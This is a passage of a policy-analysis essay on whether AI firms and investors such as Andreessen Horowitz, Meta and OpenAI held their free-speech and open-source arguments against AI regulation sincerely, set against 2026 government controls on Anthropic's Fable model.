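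OpenAI's complaint was milder. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and businesses. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. Neither statement described the request as censorship.

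Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser for a seat on a presidential advisory council, defended the controls at length in a statement that Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then acted "reluctantly". He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible.

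A person can oppose general AI rules and still support emergency action against a particular danger. Sacks's defence would be easier to accept if he had said what level of risk justified a shutdown. Instead, he argued that Anthropic was responsible for patching a jailbreak of any size, and that its own warnings about Mythos made its objections hard to believe. When it launched Fable, Anthropic had said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Only three months earlier, Sacks had endorsed Andreessen's story about a Biden plan to control AI.

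Andreessen's position is harder to establish. Coinlive, relaying another outlet, described a long satirical post in which he exaggerated the cases for and against AI regulation. He depicted regulators who stifled garage start-ups and would have banned horse-drawn carriages, but also regulation that brought safety and order along with a vast compliance industry. According to Coinlive, he drew no single conclusion.

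Ball pressed Andreessen to say plainly whether he supported "export controls on neural network parameters or not". Evidently unsatisfied with the reply, Ball then wrote that Andreessen had called Biden's reporting requirement an existential threat to American AI but considered global controls "based", a slang term of approval, when they hurt people he disliked. This is Ball's hostile paraphrase, not a quotation. Still, Andreessen does not seem to have objected to the controls when Ball directly invited him to.

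Martin Casado, Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff and Y Combinator appear to have made no public statement on the controls, though a post or podcast remark is easy to miss. It is unclear whether Horowitz commented. No person or organisation in this group is known to have objected publicly.

Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* charged that investors who had warned of such controls under Biden were now defending them or keeping quiet. It relied on the X feeds of some of Trump's prominent supporters, and the only defender it quoted was Sacks. It also understated Biden's policies by calling his 2023 order voluntary, when the order required reports, and by leaving out his export rule. But its central comparison is right, because Trump's administration took a commercial model away from the public and Biden's never did.

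Some other critics of SB 1047 objected to the restrictions. Andrew Ng, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), wrote that he did not think "export controls on Fable are appropriate". He was also angry that Anthropic had limited Fable's usefulness for building competing language models, at first without telling users. He argued that businesses and foreign governments would now look for open models that nobody could switch off. This was consistent with his case against SB 1047, which he had also seen as a threat to open AI.

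Ball called the controls "simply cartoonish" and noted that the same administration wanted to export advanced AI chips to China. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he repeated the argument he had made when Trump signed the June order, that it created an involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer, the technology analyst who had commented on the Republican platform in 2024, called the decision "truly outrageous". He acknowledged the temptation to say that Anthropic had invited it by asking for regulation, but thought people should judge it on its merits. Both men had opposed AI regulation under Democrats, and their criticism showed that opponents of earlier bills could object to these controls without supporting Anthropic's politics.

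### Possible reasons for the silence

One explanation is that the campaign against SB 1047 was largely about open source, whereas Fable and Mythos were closed, and nobody lost the right to publish weights in June 2026. However, the earlier arguments had not been limited to open models. Andreessen had said that restricting AI meant restricting math and software, with no exception for closed systems, and his firm's main principle was that government should regulate uses of AI rather than models. Lutnick's letter restricted two models for every foreign user, whatever the use. It also cut off start-ups that had begun building on Fable, which was the danger opponents meant when they warned about SB 1047's "kill switch".

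Open-weight developers may have believed that the new federal system would leave them alone. There is no way to check whether it would, because the framework is unpublished, and the June order does not distinguish between open and closed models. American export rules generally exempt published software, but the French consultancy inno³ noted that it remains unsettled how open-source exceptions apply to AI models. It thought tighter controls could even encourage companies to publish models to keep distributing them. McGuire, by contrast, told Schneider that if the government meant what it had said about Fable, he did not see how it could permit an open model as capable as Mythos, which he expected in perhaps eight months. An investor in open models therefore had reason to speak up even if the first controls did not affect those models.

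The controls were also brief, and Sacks said from the start that the administration wanted to lift them. A firm might reasonably have waited for a quick settlement, especially as the facts about the jailbreak were in dispute. But nobody outside the negotiations knew on 12 June how long they would take, and the government's control over new releases outlasted the letter, as the GPT-5.6 launch showed. Y Combinator had not waited in 2024, when it put together its founders' letter against SB 1047 within two days, more than two months before the legislature's final vote.

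Andreessen Horowitz may have objected in private. White House officials regularly consulted its chief lobbyist, and a firm with such access has little to gain from criticising officials in public. The industry's complaints had already helped to shorten the review period in the June order. The firm's founders objected privately to Biden's officials at a meeting in May 2024 and described it on a podcast two months later. They do not appear to have given a similar account of June 2026.

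## Whether the language was borrowed for tactical reasons

Speakers borrow a principle tactically when they use it because it persuades people, and drop it when it works against their interests or the audience changes. This definition is about conduct, so outsiders can test it without knowing anyone's private thoughts. They can check whether speakers held the view before it benefited them, whether they keep it when an ally is in power or when it harms their own interests, and whether their wording changes with the audience.

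An investor in open-source companies may believe in open source, may have invested because of that belief, and will still profit if legislators come to share it. A selfish motive alone doesn't make an argument wrong, just as a founder's honest fear of prison did not make the claim about SB 1047's perjury clause right. The tests are more useful for judging how well a speaker's principles predict what the speaker will do next.

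### Decades of opposition to software controls

Programmers were fighting government controls on software long before companies could make money from frontier AI models. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge him over its export. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could defeat the government-access feature of the Clipper chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration was promoting. In 2015 security researchers objected to a Commerce Department proposal to control exports of "intrusion software" because its broad definition could cover the tools they used to find and fix flaws. The government later renegotiated the underlying international agreement.

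Many engineers concluded from these disputes that broad rules on software burden researchers and honest companies while doing little to stop criminals or foreign governments. Someone with that experience could expect the same result from SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to their investments.

Netscape, the browser company Andreessen co-founded in 1994, had to give foreign customers a version with weak encryption because of American export rules. In 1995, a French student broke a message protected by it, using about 120 computers over eight days. Netscape opposed the rules, which also hurt its foreign sales. In 1998, while losing the browser market to Microsoft, it published its browser's source code, which became the basis of Mozilla. Andreessen's principles and commercial interests have aligned for thirty years. That makes it likely that he believes what he says about software controls, but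 there is no earlier period in which he held the view without profiting from it.

Martin Casado, who led Andreessen Horowitz's public opposition to SB 1047, worked on networking and cybersecurity with the intelligence agencies before he became an investor. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes him at a conference in December 2024, after the veto, saying "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." He thought he should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't drive it, as he had over SB 1047. He also allowed that making developers liable might "maybe" be worth doing for AI, though it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy. People who invoke a principle only for tactical reasons don't usually make concessions like these. However, his firm later became one of the largest funders of the 2026 election campaign.

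### Andreessen Horowitz and code as speech in cryptocurrency

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the free-speech argument about cryptocurrency before it campaigned against AI bills. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to widen its definition of an exchange. The firm feared that the rule would cover decentralised finance (DeFi), in which people trade through programs on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, instead of through a company. In a letter that April, a16z (2022) argued that the SEC would be regulating expression, because a system might have to register merely for helping buyers and sellers communicate.

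The firm went further in June 2023, the month Andreessen published his first long essay on AI. a16z (2023) told the SEC that courts had recognized that "code is speech", citing Bernstein, Junger and the DVD case. It warned that the rule could chill developers who published code without knowing that a trading system would use it. It also called the rule an effective ban on DeFi, much as Y Combinator later called SB 1047 a de facto ban on open-source AI.

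By the time of its 2022 letter, Andreessen Horowitz managed more than $8 billion in cryptocurrency funds, the first of which it had set up in 2018. The letters therefore show that the firm did not invent the argument for the AI debate, but not that it believed code was speech before it had a financial interest in that view. The firm also described the law fairly in 2023, acknowledging that courts judge rules less strictly when they are aimed at what code does.

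In other disputes, a16z left free speech out of its arguments. The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 after North Korean hackers used the service, which hides the source of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' money. a16z supported a legal challenge in Texas with its *Brief of Andreessen Horowitz as Amicus Curiae* (2023) and filed a similar brief in Florida a month later. In both, it argued that Treasury could block only property, and that nobody owned smart contracts that nobody could alter. Neither brief made a First Amendment argument, although EFF (2023) made one in the Texas case.

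That was probably good legal judgment. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas ruled against the sanctions because unalterable smart contracts are not property under the sanctions law, as the firm had argued. A similar judgment may explain why the firm did not argue that SB 1047 violated the First Amendment. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, knew the argument, because he had signed the letter telling the SEC that code is speech. But the encryption cases fit smart contracts, which are source code, much better than they fit model weights. If the firm had only wanted impressive words, it could have used the argument against Wiener anyway.

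### From regulating apps to exempting them

The firm's position that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development also resembles its earlier position on cryptocurrency. a16z crypto published *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols* in September 2022. A protocol is the underlying software that anyone can build on, while an app is the website or program through which a business lets customers use the protocol. *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part II* said that regulation should focus on businesses, not autonomous software. The firm told the SEC in 2023 that governments regulate email providers but not the protocol that carries email. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an episode of a16z's podcast, Ramaswamy and Casado used the history of encryption and cybersecurity to defend the same division for AI.

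The firm kept to this principle when Trump's appointees took over the SEC. In March 2025, a16z (2025) proposed that securities law should apply less where nobody controls a blockchain system and more traditionally where somebody does. A firm gives up nothing by asking a friendly regulator for lighter rules, so this is weak evidence of commitment to the principle.

Five months later, a16z and the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, asked the SEC to let certain trading apps operate without registering as brokers (*Recommendations Regarding a Safe Harbor for Applications from the Broker Registration Requirements*, 2025). In 2023 the firm had argued that regulation should apply to apps. The exemption would leave other laws in place, and broker rules may fit such apps badly. But the firm sought looser regulation of apps once a regulator was willing to grant it, which is a reason to doubt that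 it would accept strict laws on the use of AI if Congress wrote them.

The timing of that request counts in the firm's favour. A week earlier, a jury had convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, in a case that began under Biden and continued under Trump's Justice Department. Crypto in America's *Andreessen, DEF Push SEC for Safe Harbor to Protect DeFi Developers* described the conviction as a warning to developers that they could go to jail for building such software. Andreessen Horowitz was at least willing to ask publicly for protection while prosecutors under Trump, its ally, were winning such cases, though it asked a sympathetic SEC commissioner rather than the prosecutors.

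Andreessen Horowitz has not applied its principle about control consistently to AI. The principle supports light duties on open-weight models after release, but OpenAI and Anthropic control their closed models and run the apps people use to access them. In cryptocurrency, the firm accepted traditional regulation of apps. Yet it opposed SB 1047's safety duties for closed models as well as open ones. Lawfare has also pointed out that some supposedly decentralised cryptocurrency projects give power to founders and large investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. So even in cryptocurrency, where the firm developed the claim that nobody controls the software, the claim is doubtful for some projects.

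### How the firm's language changed with its audience

Andreessen has said openly that officials respond differently depending on the argument he makes. On Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2023, he described having two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington. In the first, he said, the government hates technology companies and wants to damage them. Once he brings up China, he said, the same person wants American AI companies to succeed (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

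The remark shows that he knew which argument persuaded officials, but not that he disbelieved it. He had also warned about China in his public essay the month before, and any competent advocate learns what listeners care about. Still, it helps explain why the super PAC his firm funded talked about China and a patchwork of state laws and rarely, if ever, about open source.

The "Little Tech" language changed more. On 1 November 2024, less than four months after publishing the Little Tech Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint policy statement with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the chief executive and president of Microsoft, one of the largest established companies. *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls AI the most consequential innovation in a generation. The version on Andreessen and Horowitz's site, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024),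 praises the role of "innovators big and small". A year earlier, Smith had told a Senate hearing that he supported licensing for some high-risk AI, the kind of rule that Andreessen had called regulatory capture.

Andreessen Horowitz benefited from the alliance. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* noted that Microsoft endorsed open-source AI in the statement, which was surprising given its close relationship with OpenAI. Start-ups also rent computing power from Microsoft and often hope to be bought by a company like it. Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in the code-sharing website GitHub, profited when Microsoft bought it in 2018. These are good commercial reasons to cooperate, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that big companies are the main threat to small ones.

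Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board since 2008, and directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests. His two roles were compatible on open source, but they conflict on competition, because Meta is the kind of incumbent that the Little Tech Agenda blamed. Techdirt argued that the board seat made the agenda seem insincere from the start.

Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, made the broader accusation within a week of the agenda's publication. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024), he called the agenda a venture capitalist's wish list and said the firm opposed big technology companies only when they competed with its own investments. He pointed to nearly $50 million in political spending, most of it to the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. The spending shows where the firm's interests lay, but an investor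 who sincerely believed in start-ups would have similar interests. The later Microsoft statement is better evidence for Karpf because it shows the firm changing how it described big companies when it wanted to work with one.

The firm could defend its silence about the June 2026 controls by pointing to the 2024 podcast in which its founders endorsed Trump. Horowitz said then that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", and Anthropic's Mythos models might meet that condition. But neither founder is known to have offered this explanation, and the firm had previously demanded strong evidence before any restriction.

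The evidence suggests that Andreessen Horowitz sincerely dislikes rules on building software and chooses the rest of its language to suit the occasion. The term "Little Tech" best fits the definition of tactical borrowing. The firm's support for open source has been steadier, though the firm has rarely had to give anything up for it. It argued that code is speech mainly where the case law was strongest, as lawyers usually do.

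### Meta

Meta is the clearest test of whether a company would keep a principle against its own interests, because its commitment to open models was a choice about its own products. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave partly commercial reasons for that choice. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not cut its revenue, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system as it had depended on Apple's phones.

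Those reasons weakened as Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and hired researchers to build a much more powerful system. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. It did not publish the weights, but said it hoped to open-source later versions.

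Zuckerberg had allowed for this in April 2024, when he told an interviewer that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. It is therefore unfair to accuse him of abandoning an absolute promise. But his statement also weakens Meta's case that summer against SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, because Meta had already reserved the right to make a similar judgment itself. Its real disagreement with Wiener was over who should make that judgment and what would happen to a company that got it wrong.

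Meta may have resisted federal control more firmly than its rivals did. Techdirt mentioned reports in June 2026 that Trump officials were furious because Meta was the only American frontier developer that would not let them vet its models before release. If the reports were right, Meta stood up to a friendly administration at some risk to itself. But by then it was protecting closed models too, so its refusal would show a commitment to its own independence rather than to openness. Meta was probably sincere when it described its strategy as open source in 2024, but that language became a poor guide to its conduct once the strategy changed.

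### OpenAI

The best documentary evidence of tactical language is an OpenAI email that was not about a bill. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was still the best short-term strategy for recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever may have thought secrecy would be safer, but he also saw that a public commitment to openness was useful for hiring and expected to drop it.

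OpenAI has borrowed this language less than the other companies in its lobbying. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models" and researchers working on a small scale. At the same hearing, he asked for a licensing agency to regulate the most capable models, including OpenAI's. Licensing could have protected OpenAI from competitors, but he proposed to exempt the small developers he said he wanted to protect.

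OpenAI's preference for federal rules over SB 1047 is fairly consistent with its request to Congress in 2026, although calling for federal action commits it to little while Congress is deadlocked. OpenAI has changed its mind more often about what it publishes than about which government should regulate it. In August 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By then, Chinese companies were winning users with their own open-weight models.

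### Independent developers and civil-liberties groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation passes all four tests. EFF calls programmers' right to develop and publish code one of its core values, and it has defended that right since Bernstein's case. It made the same argument when GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code, and again in 2026 for a closed commercial model under a Republican president. It was also willing to support SB 1047 with amendments.

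EleutherAI began in 2020 as volunteers who wanted to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, well before open models attracted large investments. Its request for clearer wording in SB 1047 was consistent with that history. Jeremy Howard and Andrew Ng had commercial interests, but they had also long taught AI online for free or cheaply, and Ng held to his position when he criticised the 2026 controls. The professors who signed the letter to Newsom had interests too mixed to judge as a group.

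Some developers also had a recent reason to fear prison. In May 2024, a month before Y Combinator's letter, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, to more than five years for money laundering, and Storm was awaiting trial in New York. Both cases concerned running a service that moved criminals' money, which is very different from making an honest mistake about an AI model. But a programmer who had followed the cases could have believed the claim about SB 1047 and signed the letter in good faith.

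### Research on corporate speech and influence

Legal scholars have studied how companies in general use the First Amendment against regulation. John Coates of Harvard found in *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015) that businesses and trade groups benefited from nearly half of recent free-speech challenges in the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, and that their share was growing. In *The New Lochner* (2016), Amanda Shanor compared corporate free-speech cases with early twentieth-century rulings that struck down labour laws in the name of freedom of contract. Their work makes it less surprising that technology companies adopted the language of free speech, but it concerns lawsuits, and most of the campaigns against frontier AI bills used that language outside court.

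In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) sorted statements from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 into themes. The main three were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to beat China. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia came close to arguing that controls are futile, saying that AI algorithms were already "widely published and available to all". IBM's Christina Montgomery asked senators to regulate specific uses rather than the technology itself, six months before Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden. Leach's example of a free-speech argument came from a senator, Richard Blumenthal, who called AI "a form of expression".

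Leach's findings suggest that free speech was a minor theme in these hearings. The findings rest on one researcher's reading of the transcripts, and she gives two different witness counts, 21 and 16, so the industry's share is uncertain. She measured what witnesses and senators said, not whether any senator changed a vote.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These figures reflect the experts' concerns and do not measure how often capture happens. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) examined how companies can use technical work on AI safety, including open model releases, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards, but did not measure how many regulators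 accepted the idea.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information through written comments alone. The study counted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and legal sources. The study did not measure whether agencies followed the comments, and its data leaves out private meetings, where a firm such as Andreessen Horowitz may have more influence.

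None of these studies tested whether companies believed their own arguments. Historians could answer that question about the tobacco industry by comparing cigarette makers' public statements with internal memos that lawsuits forced the companies to release. OpenAI's early emails are the nearest equivalent in AI. No comparable documents from Andreessen Horowitz or Meta about the campaign against SB 1047 have become public.
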